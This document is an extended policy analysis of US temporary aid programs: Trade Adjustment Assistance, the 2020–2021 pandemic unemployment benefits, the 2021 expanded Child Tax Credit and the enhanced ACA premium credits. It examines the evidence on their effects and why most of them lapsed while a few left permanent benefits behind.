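Hyman (2018) avoids this problem in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*. The department assigned petitions to investigators more or less at random, and some investigators approved far more than others in the same industry. Suppose a lenient investigator would approve 70 of 100 similar petitions and a strict one would approve 50. For the 20 petitions that only the lenient investigator would approve, whether the workers get help depends on which investigator is assigned, so any later difference between the workers in the two caseloads probably comes from the program.

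Using 20 years of Census data, Hyman found that workers who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although they gave up about $10,000 while in training. The yearly gains faded in states where training was short. I find this study more convincing than the older ones because it deals directly with how participants differ from other workers. However, it measures the effect for borderline petitions, which may differ from the effect for clear cases, and it cannot separate the value of the training from that of the income support.

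Wage insurance has equally good evidence. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares workers who lost their jobs just after turning 50, and so could claim it, with workers who were slightly too young. Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percent in the first two years, but the effect then faded to nothing. Over four years, eligibility raised total earnings by about $18,000, mostly because people went back to work sooner. The extra taxes and lower spending on other benefits more than covered the cost to the government.

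The earnings results suggest that wage insurance did not, on average, lead people to take bad jobs that left them stuck with low pay when the subsidy ended. But all of these workers were about 50, with perhaps 15 years of work left. A 30-year-old would have more to gain from retraining, so the results may not carry over to younger workers.

### The problem of proof

The program reached few displaced workers, even if it worked for those it reached. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimate that competition from China destroyed as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Between 2004 and 2006 the program covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. At that rate, covering 2 million people would have taken about 15 years.

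Proof was a large part of the difficulty, because a layoff usually has several causes. Suppose a factory cuts 100 jobs, 40 because of imports, 35 because of a recession and 25 because of new machinery. Under the 1962 law, imports had to matter more than all the other causes combined, so these workers would not qualify. They would also have had to show that a tariff cut was the major cause of the increase in imports. Under the 1974 test, imports only had to contribute importantly, so all 100 workers would probably qualify, including the 60 who lost their jobs for other reasons.

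Nobody can observe these shares in practice. High oil prices, a recession, and Japanese competition were all hurting auto sales in 1980, and the department approved nearly everyone who applied from the industry. A strict test leaves out many people harmed by trade, while a loose one pays many people who were not. Congress tried both, and the cost of the loose version led to the cuts of 1981.

Approval also depended on who made the decision. The approval rate swung by 67 percentage points when the administration changed, and Hyman's study was possible only because investigators often disagreed. Appeals were slow. Brooks-Rubin's *The Certification Process for Trade Adjustment Assistance* describes a four-year case brought by former Chevron employees that the judge called "a monument to the flaws and dysfunctions" in the department's work.

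Some of the workers the program missed never applied. In the late 1970s, workers and unions typically took seven months to file a petition, and only a third of recipients knew they could get training. A simpler eligibility test would not have solved that problem, though automatic enrollment might have. Enrollment matters again because members of Congress have cited the program as a model for helping workers displaced by AI.

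Two other American schemes avoided much of the difficulty by shifting the burden of proof away from workers. In 1936 the railroads and their unions agreed that workers who lost their jobs in a merger would receive 60 percent of their pay for up to five years, depending on length of service, and Congress later made protection a condition of rail mergers. Under the terms that regulators adopted in 1979, a worker only has to identify the merger and the relevant facts, and the railroad must then prove that something else caused the loss. This works because a merger has a date, a list of affected jobs and a company that can pay.

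When Congress expanded Redwood National Park in California in 1978, it presumed that any ordinary layoff by an affected timber company before October 1980 was due to the park, so workers did not have to prove the cause. That period included part of a housing slump, and some of them would probably have lost their jobs anyway. Congress accepted the cost of covering those workers for one industry in a small area and for a fixed period. A similar presumption for trade would have covered much of American manufacturing.

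## Pandemic unemployment benefits in the United States, 2020 to 2021

Trade Adjustment Assistance required workers to show why they had lost their jobs, but in March 2020 Congress chose to pay nearly anyone who reported that the pandemic had put them out of work. Unemployment rose from 3.5 percent in February to 14.7 percent in April, the highest rate since 1941. Congress acted within two months of the start of the recession (Isaacs and Whittaker 2020, *Comparing the Congressional Response to the Great Recession and the COVID-19-Related Recession*), whereas the eight earlier extensions of unemployment benefits took 13 months on average.

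President Trump signed the CARES Act on March 27. It created three temporary programs, which the federal government paid for and the states ran alongside regular unemployment insurance:

- Federal Pandemic Unemployment Compensation added $600 a week to every unemployment check.
- Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) covered people whom regular insurance leaves out, such as the self-employed, gig workers and parents who had to stay home because schools had closed.
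- Pandemic Emergency Unemployment Compensation (PEUC) gave 13 more weeks to people who had used up their regular benefits.

Of the three programs, only the extra weeks of benefits were a standard response to a recession, but the other two also had precedents. Congress based PUA's rules on Disaster Unemployment Assistance, a permanent program for people who lose work in a natural disaster. It had also added a $25 weekly supplement to benefits in 2009 and let it lapse in 2010, then brought it back in 2020 at $600. Higgs's theory predicts a larger payment in the next crisis, although a slump this deep would probably have led to one anyway.

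### Why most recipients got more than their old pay

Congress chose $600 because it would bring the average worker close to full pay. A supplement tied to each person's past wages would have been more precise, but many state computer systems could not calculate one, according to Brookings' *Lessons learned from expanded unemployment insurance during COVID-19* (2022). Everyone therefore got the same amount, which was largest relative to past wages for the lowest paid.

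Take a worker who earned $600 a week in a state that replaces half of wages. The table compares this worker's replacement rate, meaning benefits as a share of previous earnings, with that of someone who earned twice as much:

| Weekly income | Earned $600 | Earned $1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| State benefit alone | $300 (50%) | $600 (50%) |
| With the $600 supplement | $900 (150%) | $1,200 (100%) |
| With the later $300 supplement | $600 (100%) | $900 (75%) |

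In a state that replaced half of lost wages, regular benefits plus the $600 weekly supplement exceeded the wages of anyone who had earned less than $1,200 a week. Holzer, Hubbard and Strain (2021) cite an estimate in *Did Pandemic Unemployment Benefits Reduce Employment?* that 76 percent of eligible workers could receive more in benefits than they had lost in earnings. The median replacement rate was 145 percent.

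### The end dates

The drafters had to guess in March 2020 how long the pandemic would last. They set the supplement to end in July and the other two programs in December. Congress then moved the dates twice:

| Last week paid | What was due to stop | People affected | Unemployment rate (approximate) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 25, 2020 | $600 supplement | About 30 million weekly claims in June | 10% | Lapsed; a $300 stopgap followed |
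| September 5, 2020 | $300 stopgap | Recipients in states that had joined | 8% | Lapsed until late December |
| December 26, 2020 | PUA and PEUC | Millions | 7% | Renewed a day late, with a $300 supplement |
| March 13, 2021 | All three programs | 13.8 million on PUA or PEUC in late February | 6% | Renewed |
| June 12 to July 31, 2021 | Some or all programs in 24 states | Over 2 million lost everything, over 1 million lost $300 a week | 6% | States left early |
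| September 4, 2021 | All three programs | 7.5 million due to lose everything, 3 million to lose $300 a week | 5% | Ended |

The claims figure for June 2020 comes from Brookings, which put the cost of benefits at close to $120 billion a month.

In July 2020 congressional Democrats wanted to keep the $600, and some Republicans proposed $400. They could not agree, so the lower-paid worker in the example went from $900 a week to $300. On August 8 President Trump used disaster relief money to create Lost Wages Assistance, which offered $300 a week and asked states to add $100. Most states had no money for their share, so the administration let them count the benefits they were already paying.

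Fewer than half the states had begun payments when the money ran out on September 5, according to *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (Evermore 2026). Evermore works for the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for more generous benefits. By her account, the House passed a bill with a $600 supplement on October 1, and the administration offered $400 two weeks later. Both sides wanted to pay something, but because the earlier supplement had expired and they could not agree on the rest of the package, claimants received no supplement for almost four months.

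On December 27, the day after PUA and PEUC ran out, President Trump signed a law that extended both to mid-March and restored the supplement at $300. Payments still paused in January while states reprogrammed their computers. President Biden signed the next renewal, the American Rescue Plan, on March 11, 2021, three days before the programs would have expired. It set them to end in September and removed the December law's phase-out, so everyone still receiving benefits would lose them in the same week.

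The Century Foundation (2021), a think tank that wanted the programs to continue, projected that 7.5 million people would lose all benefits, 4.2 million of them on PUA and 3.3 million on PEUC. Claim counts overstated the number of people claiming benefits throughout the pandemic, as the Economic Policy Institute (2020) warned when the official total was 28 million. But even half of 7.5 million would be nearly three times the 1.3 million who lost benefits in December 2013.

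Extended Benefits, a permanent program that activates when a state's unemployment is high, helped very few of the workers whose pandemic benefits ended in September 2021. It was active in 51 jurisdictions in August 2020 but in only ten a year later. Six of those ten took part only while the federal government paid the full cost, and that full funding also ended in September. The Century Foundation expected only Alaska, Connecticut, New Jersey and New Mexico to continue paying Extended Benefits.

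### The states that left early

The CARES Act let each state join the programs through an agreement with the Department of Labor and leave with 30 days' notice. Montana announced on May 4, 2021, that it would leave. Three days later, a weak national jobs report strengthened the complaint that benefits were keeping people from work, and more states followed.

Twenty-six states announced that they would leave the programs early, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance (UI) Benefits* (2022). Twenty ended all three programs. Alaska, Arizona, Florida and Ohio ended the supplement but kept the extra weeks and the wider coverage. Courts ordered Indiana and Maryland to keep paying benefits.

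The governors who ended the programs early, most of them Republicans, said that employers could not find workers. Local unemployment does not fully explain their decisions, because six of their states had rates above the national average that June. Continuing the programs past September required approval from both houses of Congress and the president, but the agreements let a single governor end them in a state three months sooner.

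### What the exits did to jobs and income

The exits let economists compare similar unemployed people who lost their benefits at different times. *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance* (Coombs, Dube and colleagues, 2021) uses bank records from Earnin, an app that advances wages to mostly low-income workers. It follows 18,648 users who were drawing benefits and had no paycheck in late April, and compares those in 19 states that left in June with those in 23 that stayed. People in the states that stayed had been out of work longer on average, so the paper reweights them to match people in the states that left.

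By early August the exits had reduced the share of people drawing benefits by 35 percentage points but raised the share with a job by only 4.4 points, from 21.5 to 25.9 percent. About one in eight of those who lost benefits had therefore found work because of the change. Average benefits fell by $278 a week, earnings rose by $14, and spending fell by $145.

The effect on employment grew over time. Coombs, Dube and colleagues (2022) found a gain of 6.8 percentage points by early September, when people had lost an average of $2,529 in benefits and earned an extra $292. The Department of Labor's May 2026 review, *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance*, rates this causal evidence as moderate because other differences between the states could have contributed.

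Most of the employment gain came from people whose benefits stopped completely. Among those who had lost their jobs before March 2021, many of whom were on PUA or PEUC, the exits raised employment by 23 percent. Among people who lost jobs in May and still had months of regular benefits left, the increase was 2 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. Losing $300 a week seems to have affected employment much less than losing all benefits.

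Holzer, Hubbard and Strain reached a much larger estimate with the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They compared 18 states that ended both the supplement and PUA in June with 24 states and the District of Columbia that kept them. Among unemployed people aged 25 to 54 in the states that kept the benefits, about 21 percent found a job each month. Ending the benefits in June raised this rate by 14 points, or about two-thirds. They also calculated that the national unemployment rate would have been about 0.3 points lower in July and August if every state had ended the benefits in June. Ending them also reduced the share of households that had no difficulty covering their expenses by about 2 points.

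*Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* (Ganong, Greig and colleagues, 2022) mostly covers an earlier period, April 2020 to February 2021, using data on about 1.5 million unemployment spells among JPMorgan Chase customers. The share of recipients who found a new job each week rose by 0.76 percentage points when the $600 supplement ended and fell by 0.59 points when the $300 supplement began. Comparing workers whose benefits changed by a larger percentage with those whose benefits changed less gave effects about twice as large, but still small by the standards of pre-pandemic research.

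One estimate of the effect on spending compares people who received their first check promptly with people who lost jobs at the same time but waited until June. Those paid promptly spent 42 cents of each extra dollar within a month. Estimates based on later changes in the supplement were about 30 cents. Overall, the supplements explained about 5 percent of the shortfall in employment and more than 20 percent of the recovery in spending.

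### Why the estimates differ

Holzer et al. measured how often job seekers found work in a given month. Coombs et al. counted paychecks among everyone drawing benefits, including people not looking for work because they were caring for children or avoiding infection. The same policy can therefore show a large percentage change in one study and a small one in the other. A 14-point rise in job finding among the unemployed is also a smaller change when measured across the whole labor force, of which they were about 6 percent.

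Timing also matters because employers were hiring few new workers in 2020 and many people were afraid of the virus. By the summer of 2021, vaccines were available and job openings were plentiful, so benefits could affect people's decisions about work more. The Chase study also isolated the effect of the supplement, while the states that left in June mostly ended the other programs at the same time.

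Some of the gap is probably noise. The household survey follows few unemployed people in each state, and correcting answers that looked mistaken raised the estimate for ages 16 to 64 from 8 points to 13. Arindrajit Dube, one of Coombs's coauthors, used the same survey through July and found that job finding rose by about 25 percent, well short of two-thirds.

Even the largest estimate implies that most people who lost benefits did not quickly find a job. It is harder to show that the cutoff raised total hiring. Employers added 2.2 million jobs in the four months before the programs ended nationally and 2.3 million in the four months after, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities.

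### Why Congress let the programs end

The governors cited labor shortages as their reason for leaving the programs, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called for an end to the enhanced benefits after the April 2021 jobs report. By that summer, consumer prices were rising by about 5 percent a year, which made more stimulus harder to defend. But Congress had set the September end date in March, before most of the evidence of labor shortages or inflation appeared. Neither explains the July 2020 lapse, because inflation was low and jobs were scarce then.

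The benefits may not have caused much of the worker shortage. Raymond Kluender, another of Coombs's coauthors, suggested in Harvard Magazine's *Why Aid Cuts Didn't End Worker Shortages* that some people were avoiding jobs with a high risk of infection.

Fraud was a serious problem from May 2020, when international crime rings began filing claims in other people's names. Some states paused all payments while they worked out how to block the fraudulent claims. PUA was especially vulnerable because states had no employer records for the self-employed. Congress still renewed the programs twice after the fraud was widely known. In December 2020 it required identity checks and proof of past work, and in March 2021 it gave the Labor Department $2 billion for administration, including fraud prevention (Congressional Research Service). Fraud therefore affected the programs' rules more than their end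 date, though it probably weakened the case for making PUA permanent.

State computer systems failed badly. By June 2020 states were paying only about half of approved claims within 21 days, and Wisconsin's agency answered fewer than 1 percent of calls that spring. These failures did not stop either renewal. But because the systems could not handle a supplement tied to wages, Congress paid a flat amount, which raised most recipients' benefits above their previous wages. That gave opponents their best argument against renewing the supplement.

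The supplement's end date best explains its lapse in July 2020. The House and the administration both supported a supplement, and payments would probably have continued if stopping them had required a vote.

It explains less about the lapse in September 2021. Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress, and they had passed the March law without Republican votes. Fox Business' *Extra unemployment benefits to end for 7.5M workers in September* reported that a month before the deadline, the White House had not decided whether to support an extension. Business Insider's *Unemployment aid will vanish for 7.5 million workers in September* (2021) reported that nobody in Washington had a plan to extend the benefits.

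The final decision is consistent with the earlier programs, all of which Congress ended when unemployment was roughly 5 to 7 percent. Long-term unemployment was again unusually high. In June 2021, 42 percent of unemployed people had been out of work for six months or more. They made up about 2.5 percent of the labor force, the same share as when the 2008 program ended.

Senator Ron Wyden, who chaired the Finance Committee, wanted to tie the benefits to economic conditions. If the benefits had continued until national unemployment fell below 6.5 percent, the threshold for one of the Extended Benefits options, the supplement would not have lapsed in July 2020. But unemployment had fallen to about 6 percent by March 2021, so the same rule would have ended the programs about six months before Congress did.

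### Tens of millions of recipients, few defenders

The programs paid $850 billion to 53 million people, by Evermore's count. Unemployment benefits of all kinds kept 4.7 million people above the official poverty line in 2020, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. Evermore writes that the programs ended "with little fanfare," although policy feedback theory suggests that programs this large would create defenders.

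One reason is that most recipients had already left the program. By September 2021 about four in five of the 53 million were no longer drawing a pandemic benefit, if the Century Foundation's projection is right. Those who remained included drivers, hairdressers, parents and laid-off restaurant workers, who had no common workplace or organization. Most of them presumably hoped to be off the program soon, whereas the pensioners Andrea Campbell studied expected to draw their benefits for life.

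The early exits also meant that many people no longer had a reason to object when the federal benefits expired in September. Twenty states had already ended all of them, so 40 senators represented states where a renewal would have helped nobody unless the governor agreed to rejoin. The exits also divided the blame, since recipients in Texas lost benefits in June because of the governor, while those in California lost them in September because Congress didn't renew them.

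Recipients also did little to prepare for changes in their benefits. Ganong and his coauthors could match the spending data only by assuming that households behaved as if each change surprised them, even when the law had set the date. People who do not cut their spending before a deadline seem unlikely to campaign against it, although the study did not cover politics.

Many recipients also had reason to resent the program. Several states had asked PUA claimants only once, on the first application, why they were out of work. In the fall of 2020 the Labor Department told states that they needed an answer for every week. States then asked everyone they had paid that year for the missing answers, and people who did not reply officially owed the money back, even if they had been entitled to it. Congress did not let states forgive these debts until December.

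Some claimants fought to keep their benefits, mostly in court. Lawsuits in Indiana and Maryland kept payments going for hundreds of thousands of people. A lawsuit required only a few plaintiffs and a favorable state law, while renewing the benefits required a majority in Congress.

### What remained of the system

All three programs lapsed, and Congress made none of their features permanent. Thirteen states had adopted the more responsive trigger for Extended Benefits, but only for as long as the federal government paid the full cost, so they lost it in September 2021. Florida ties the length of regular benefits to its unemployment rate, which cut the maximum for new claims to 12 weeks in January 2022. North Carolina's maximum was also 12 weeks that month.

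Brookings recommended keeping a permanent version of PUA so that states would not have to build a new program during the next rush of claims. Congress has not created a permanent version, although several later reform bills draw on the pandemic programs.

The funding for better administration did not last either. Congress cut it in half in 2023, and in 2025 the Trump administration took back some of the money that had already reached the states, according to Evermore. She argues that state systems are still unprepared for mass layoffs, whether AI or an ordinary recession causes them.

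States are still closing out the pandemic unemployment programs. The Department of Labor's *COVID-19 Information for State Unemployment Insurance Agencies* lists funding for this work through June 2027, almost six years after the last week of benefits.

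## Other pandemic benefits for American households, 2020 to 2026

Congress also funded pandemic benefits that did not depend on losing a job. Most lapsed, as the unemployment programs did, but several left smaller permanent benefits in place. The amounts and dates below come mainly from the National Academies.

| Benefit | What households received | End | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus checks | Up to $1,200 per adult and $500 per child, then $600 and later $1,400 per person | 2021 | Lapse |
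| Expanded Child Tax Credit | Up to $3,600 per child under 6 and $3,000 per older child | December 2021 | Lapse |
| Universal school meals | Free breakfast and lunch for every pupil | June 2022 | Lapse, though some states continued them |
| Food stamp emergency allotments | The maximum benefit for every household in the program | February 2023 | Lapse |
| Continuous Medicaid coverage | Public health insurance that states could not withdraw | March 2023 | Lapse, with residue for children |
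| Pandemic EBT | Grocery money to replace missed school meals | 2023 | Residue |
| Emergency rental aid | Up to 12 months of back rent and 3 months of future rent | September 2025, the last date for spending the money | Lapse |
| Enhanced health insurance credits | Premiums of no more than 8.5 percent of income for a standard plan | December 2025 | One renewal, then lapse |

Medicaid and the health credits pay for insurance, so they are not strictly emergency transfers. They are still a useful comparison because Congress gave them temporary terms in the same crisis. The health credits also ran for nearly five years, long enough to test whether a benefit is more likely to survive the longer it has been in place.

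The stimulus checks needed no end date because each law paid for a single round. A married couple with two young children and an income under $150,000 received $3,400, $2,400 and $5,600 in the three rounds, or $11,400 in all. Some members of Congress wanted a fourth round, or a law that would send checks automatically in future downturns, but they fell well short of a majority because of worries about inflation. Like the weekly unemployment supplement, the checks were larger than in the previous recession. In 2008 the same family would have received at most $1,800.

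### The 2021 Child Tax Credit

Before 2021, the Child Tax Credit was worth up to $2,000 a child, but a family that owed no income tax could get at most $1,400 a child. About 27 million children got less than the full amount because their parents earned too little, according to Jamila Michener's *Policy Feedback in the Pandemic* (2023).

In March 2021 Congress expanded the child tax credit for one year. It raised the amount, included 17-year-olds, and made the full credit available to parents with no earnings. The Treasury used past tax records to find most families, so they did not have to apply. From July 15 to December 15 it sent them half of the credit in monthly payments of up to $300 for a child under 6 and $250 for an older one. Parents claimed the other half when they filed their taxes in 2022.

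The money reached about 61 million children. Parents who did not normally file taxes had to sign up, and up to 4 million eligible children missed the monthly payments. Most of these children were in the poorest families, whom the new rules were meant to help.

Child poverty, by a measure that counts government benefits as income, fell from 9.7 percent in 2020 to 5.2 percent in 2021, the lowest rate on record. It rose to 12.4 percent in 2022, about where it had been before the pandemic. Stimulus checks and larger food benefits account for part of the fall, and the National Academies stress that these benefits would have lifted many children out of poverty even without the tax credits.

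Columbia University researchers estimated that the 2022 child poverty rate would have been 8.1 percent if the expanded Child Tax Credit had continued, according to *When COVID Aid Stopped, Millions of Children Lost Out*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College. By that estimate, the end of the expansion explains 4.3 points of the 7.2-point rise in child poverty, or about 60 percent.

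Critics expected the 2021 child tax credit payments to discourage parents from working, but studies found no such effect, according to the Los Angeles Times' *You're not getting child tax credit checks anymore. Here's why*. Few parents would quit a job over six monthly payments with a known end date, so the studies could not show how parents would respond to a permanent benefit.

### Why Congress chose one year

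The credit cost about $100 billion a year. Congress's budget estimates cover ten years, so a permanent version would have added roughly $1 trillion to a $1.9 trillion relief package. Because Democrats held only 50 Senate seats, they passed the package through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority but bars a bill from increasing deficits beyond the years the budget covers.

Supporters accepted the end date partly because they thought the payments would become so popular that Congress would feel compelled to extend them. Michener points out that this was policy feedback theory in practice, with less than a year for the feedback to develop.

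President Biden proposed continuing the larger credit through 2025. In November 2021 the House passed, by seven votes, a bill that extended the larger amounts for one more year and permanently made the full credit available to parents without earnings. The bill needed the vote of every Democratic senator, but Joe Manchin of West Virginia refused to support it, and the Senate never voted on it.

Supporters tried several more times to expand the credit. In August 2022 the Senate voted 97 to 1 against Senator Bernie Sanders's amendment to restore the larger credit. Nearly all Democrats opposed it to protect a climate and health bill they had negotiated with Manchin. That December, negotiators failed to agree on a deal to pair the credit with expiring corporate tax breaks. The House passed a much smaller expansion in early 2024, but Senate Republicans blocked it in August. The permanent increase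 to $2,200 in 2025 included annual inflation adjustments, but parents with little or no income still cannot get the full amount.

### Testing the explanations

Manchin and Republican senators said the credit cost too much and would add to inflation. More than 200 economists replied that a program costing less than 0.4 percent of GDP was too small to have much effect on prices.

In August 2022, when consumer prices were rising by more than 8 percent a year, the same Senate renewed the enhanced health insurance credits for three years, with Manchin's vote. Inflation therefore did not rule out every renewal. The health credits were much cheaper than the child credit, at about $35 billion a year according to Human Rights Watch (2026), and the bill that contained them raised more money than it spent. The child credit's cost did count against it, mainly because it left too little room for anything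 else in a bill that had to satisfy all 50 Democrats.

Besides objecting to the cost, Manchin wanted a work requirement and an income limit of $60,000 per household, and he reportedly told colleagues that parents would spend the money on drugs. A work requirement would have excluded many of the poor families that the 2021 rules had added.

Manchin's vote was decisive only because the larger child tax credit had an end date. If the credit had been permanent, the House and President Biden, who both supported it, could have blocked a repeal. But Congress would also have needed Manchin's vote to make it permanent in March 2021.

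The polls showed support without much enthusiasm. In an August 2021 survey that Michener cites, 57 percent favored the credit, compared with 66 percent for food stamps. About 63 percent supported programs for families with children, compared with 81 percent for programs for older people and 85 percent for programs for disabled people. Mariely López-Santana, who ran the survey with a colleague, found that even recipients did not become advocates for the credit, according to the Niskanen Center's *Lessons from the COVID-era Welfare Expansion*. Support of 57 percent might have deterred senators from repealing a permanent benefit, but it put little pressure on them to renew a temporary one.

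Natasha Pilkauskas, a poverty researcher at the University of Michigan, suggested that some parents mistook the monthly payments for another round of stimulus. This is plausible because a couple with one toddler could have received $4,200 in stimulus checks that spring and then $300 a month from July. But she offered this as a possible explanation, not a survey result, and the government had sent families letters explaining the monthly payments.

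The short payment period is harder to dismiss. Congress was debating the extension before families had received half of the money, and advocacy groups had only a few months to organize those families. Michener contrasts this with Social Security, which 68 percent of Americans supported in 1936 and 96 percent in 1944. But Social Security did not pay monthly benefits until 1940, so the 68 percent cannot have come from people's experience of receiving checks. Social Security seems to have started with more support than the child credit had, which makes the comparison less helpful.

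The end date and the 50–50 Senate explain how the credit ended. The polls and the short payment period help explain why senators faced so little backlash for ending it. It is unclear whether a longer payment period would have saved the credit, but the health insurance credits provide a test.

### What survived

Several smaller benefits became permanent, most of them through a different route:

| What survived | Who decided | What it provides | Later changes |
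|---|---|---|---|
| Summer food benefit | Congress, December 2022 | About $120 per eligible child each summer, from 2024 | Thirteen states have declined to take part |
| Higher food stamp amounts | Department of Agriculture, August 2021 | Maximum benefits about 21 percent above the old food plan | In 2025 Congress stopped future reviews from raising the cost |
| Year-round Medicaid for children | Congress, December 2022 | Twelve months of coverage even if family income rises | In 2025 the Trump administration stopped approving longer guarantees |
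| State child credits | State legislatures | Varies, up to $1,750 per child in Minnesota | Some states made theirs temporary |
| State school meals | State legislatures and Colorado's voters | Free meals for every pupil in at least eight states | Depends on state budgets |

In December 2022, Congress passed a general spending bill that created two of these benefits and set end dates for two of the largest emergency programs, the food stamp allotments and continuous Medicaid coverage. Neither program had a fixed end date before then, because both depended on the government's declaration of a public health emergency. Ending them earlier than expected counted as a saving in the budget estimates, and Congress spent part of it on the summer food benefit and the coverage guarantee for children.

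The summer benefit grew out of Pandemic EBT, which gave families grocery money on a payment card when schools closed. It addresses a recurring need, because children from poor families lose their school lunches every summer. It could be called a conversion of Pandemic EBT, but it is much smaller. Pandemic EBT cost $70.9 billion over three and a half years, or about $20 billion a year. The summer benefit reached about 21 million children in 2024, which at $120 each comes to $2.5 billion.

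The end of continuous Medicaid coverage affected far more people than the children's guarantee helped. States rechecked everyone's eligibility, removing over 25 million people and renewing coverage for more than 56 million. Georgetown University researchers estimated that 3.5 million children had lost coverage by early 2024, and paperwork problems accounted for most removals. The new guarantee keeps an eligible child insured for a year at a time, but it does not help a child whose parents miss the renewal. Congress also gave states a permanent option to extend Medicaid for new mothers to a year after birth.

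The increase in food stamps did not require a new vote because Congress had ordered the Department of Agriculture in 2018 to review the model grocery budget that determines the size of benefits. The department finished the review in August 2021. The higher amounts took effect on October 1, the day after a temporary 15 percent increase ended, so many recipients' benefits never fell back to the old level. This has been the largest lasting federal change from the pandemic benefits, since it raised payments throughout a program that serves about 40 million people.

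When Congress cut food stamps in July 2025, permanent authority protected the earlier increase in benefits but did less to protect people's eligibility. The new law extended work requirements to more adults, including parents of teenagers, and made many states pay part of the cost of benefits. It also added work requirements to Medicaid for many adults. The Congressional Budget Office expects about 10 million people to lose health insurance because of the law.

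State child credits are less clearly a result of the pandemic. California created the first credit for young children in 2019 and dropped its earnings requirement in July 2022. By early 2023 a dozen states and cities had some version. New Jersey and Vermont had made theirs permanent, while New Mexico passed a short-term one. The federal experiment probably encouraged the newer credits, since several also went to parents with no earnings.

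The link between the pandemic benefit and later state policy is closer for school meals. California and Maine adopted free meals for all pupils in 2021, before the federal waivers that allowed them had expired. Colorado's voters approved a tax increase on high earners in 2022 to pay for the same policy. Schools had already been serving every child for free, so these states needed money to continue but did not need a new system.

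These remaining benefits replaced little of what the poorest families lost. In a state with no child credit of its own, a parent with no earnings and children aged 4 and 8 could receive $6,600 from the federal child credit for 2021 and nothing for 2022. From 2024 the family could get about $240 a year from the summer food benefit, if its state took part.

### The enhanced health insurance credits

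The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created marketplaces where people without insurance from an employer or the government can buy their own. It also created permanent tax credits that lower the premiums, but only for households with incomes up to 400 percent of the poverty level. In March 2021 Congress removed the income limit and made the credits larger at every income level for two years. The August 2022 law extended both changes through 2025.

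As a simplified example, suppose a single person earns $64,000 and a standard plan for someone that age costs $900 a month, or $10,800 a year. Under the enhanced rules, this person would pay at most 8.5 percent of income, or $5,440. The 2027 income limit for a single person in most states is $63,840 (Henderson 2026, *ACA Subsidies Deadline*), so the same person would get no credit and pay the full $10,800.

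Marketplace enrollment more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, and about nine in ten people with marketplace plans received the enhanced credits. The credits were a much better test of policy feedback theory than the child credit because they lasted nearly five years, most recipients drew them month after month, and insurers and hospitals also had reasons to defend them.

Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2025, and their July tax law did not extend the enhanced Affordable Care Act premium credits. In the fall, Democratic senators refused to pass a spending bill without an extension. The government shut down for 43 days, but Republicans did not agree to extend the credits. In December, a three-year extension won a majority in the Senate but not the 60 votes it needed, and the credits expired at the end of the month.

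The House then passed a three-year extension on January 8, 2026, by 230 to 196 (Michigan Public, *House votes to renew ACA subsidies*, 2026). Seventeen Republicans voted with the Democrats, although Republican leaders had tried to keep the bill from reaching a vote. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said there was "no appetite" for an extension there (Peller, Chang and Parkinson, *17 House Republicans vote with Democrats to extend Obamacare subsidies*, 2026). Talks on a narrower bipartisan bill faded by February.

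Keeping the same plan would have cost the average subsidized enrollee 114 percent more in 2026, according to *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million* by KFF, a health policy research organization. Many people moved to cheaper plans, so the average payment rose by 58 percent instead. KFF's *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* (2026) reports that the number of people with paid-up coverage fell from 21.8 million in February 2025 to 19.2 million a year later, the first decline since 2019.

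The Department of Health and Human Services suggested that a crackdown on fraudulent enrollment caused the decline, according to ABC11's *Millions drop Obamacare health coverage after subsidies expire and costs rise* (2026). The administration canceled 760,000 enrollments as unauthorized, according to Appleby's *Big Win Sets Up Democrats To Intensify Probe of Trump’s Obamacare Purge* (2026). Even if all of these cancellations had occurred during the decline, they would account for less than a third of it.

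New Mexico is the strongest evidence that price affected enrollment. It was the only state to fully replace the lost federal money and the only one where enrollment rose, by 14 percent. Enrollment fell by 15 percent in states that use the federal marketplace and by 6 percent in states that run their own, including the nine that paid for subsidies. States that pay for subsidies may also work harder to keep people enrolled, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of price.

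Democrats campaigned on health costs and won both houses in November 2026. Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become speaker, plans early votes on restoring the credits, but a bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump posted a picture of a red hat with the word "VETO" on election night (Freking (2026), in *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare*). Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House if every member votes. Democrats had won 259 seats by December 3, with three races undecided (Beeton (2026), in *Elections Have Consequences*). Even if they win all three, they would need 28 Republicans to override a veto, and 17 voted for the extension in January.

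As of early December 2026, the enhanced credits remain lapsed, so people are buying insurance for 2027 under the old rules. The deadline for coverage that starts in January is December 15, and the new Congress does not meet until January 3.

Nearly five years of payments did not save the health credits, but they did make ending them more contentious. The child credit ended with little public protest, while the dispute over the health credits led to a long shutdown, a revolt by House Republicans and a promise of early votes in the next Congress. Recipients and their allies could make the expiration politically damaging, but preventing it still required a new law.

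The permanent part of the same program shows how much the legal default mattered. Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2017, as they did in 2025. In 2017 they tried to repeal much of the Affordable Care Act, but their last attempt failed in the Senate, 49 to 51, and the original credits survived. In 2025 they could let the enhanced credits expire without passing a bill. The comparison is imperfect, because the 2017 bills threatened far more than the credits and Republicans had a smaller Senate majority.

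### What separates residue from lapse

The federal benefits that led to permanent changes were all built on permanent programs. Food stamps, Medicaid and school meals already had offices, eligibility rules and money. Emergency rental aid had no such program. Congress provided $46.55 billion, but many states had to build a system from scratch. By August 2021 they had spent only 11 percent of the money and helped 500,000 of 2.8 million applicants. Many renters may not have known that the help came from the federal government, since they applied through a local office. When the money ran out, there was no national program that could continue on a smaller scale.

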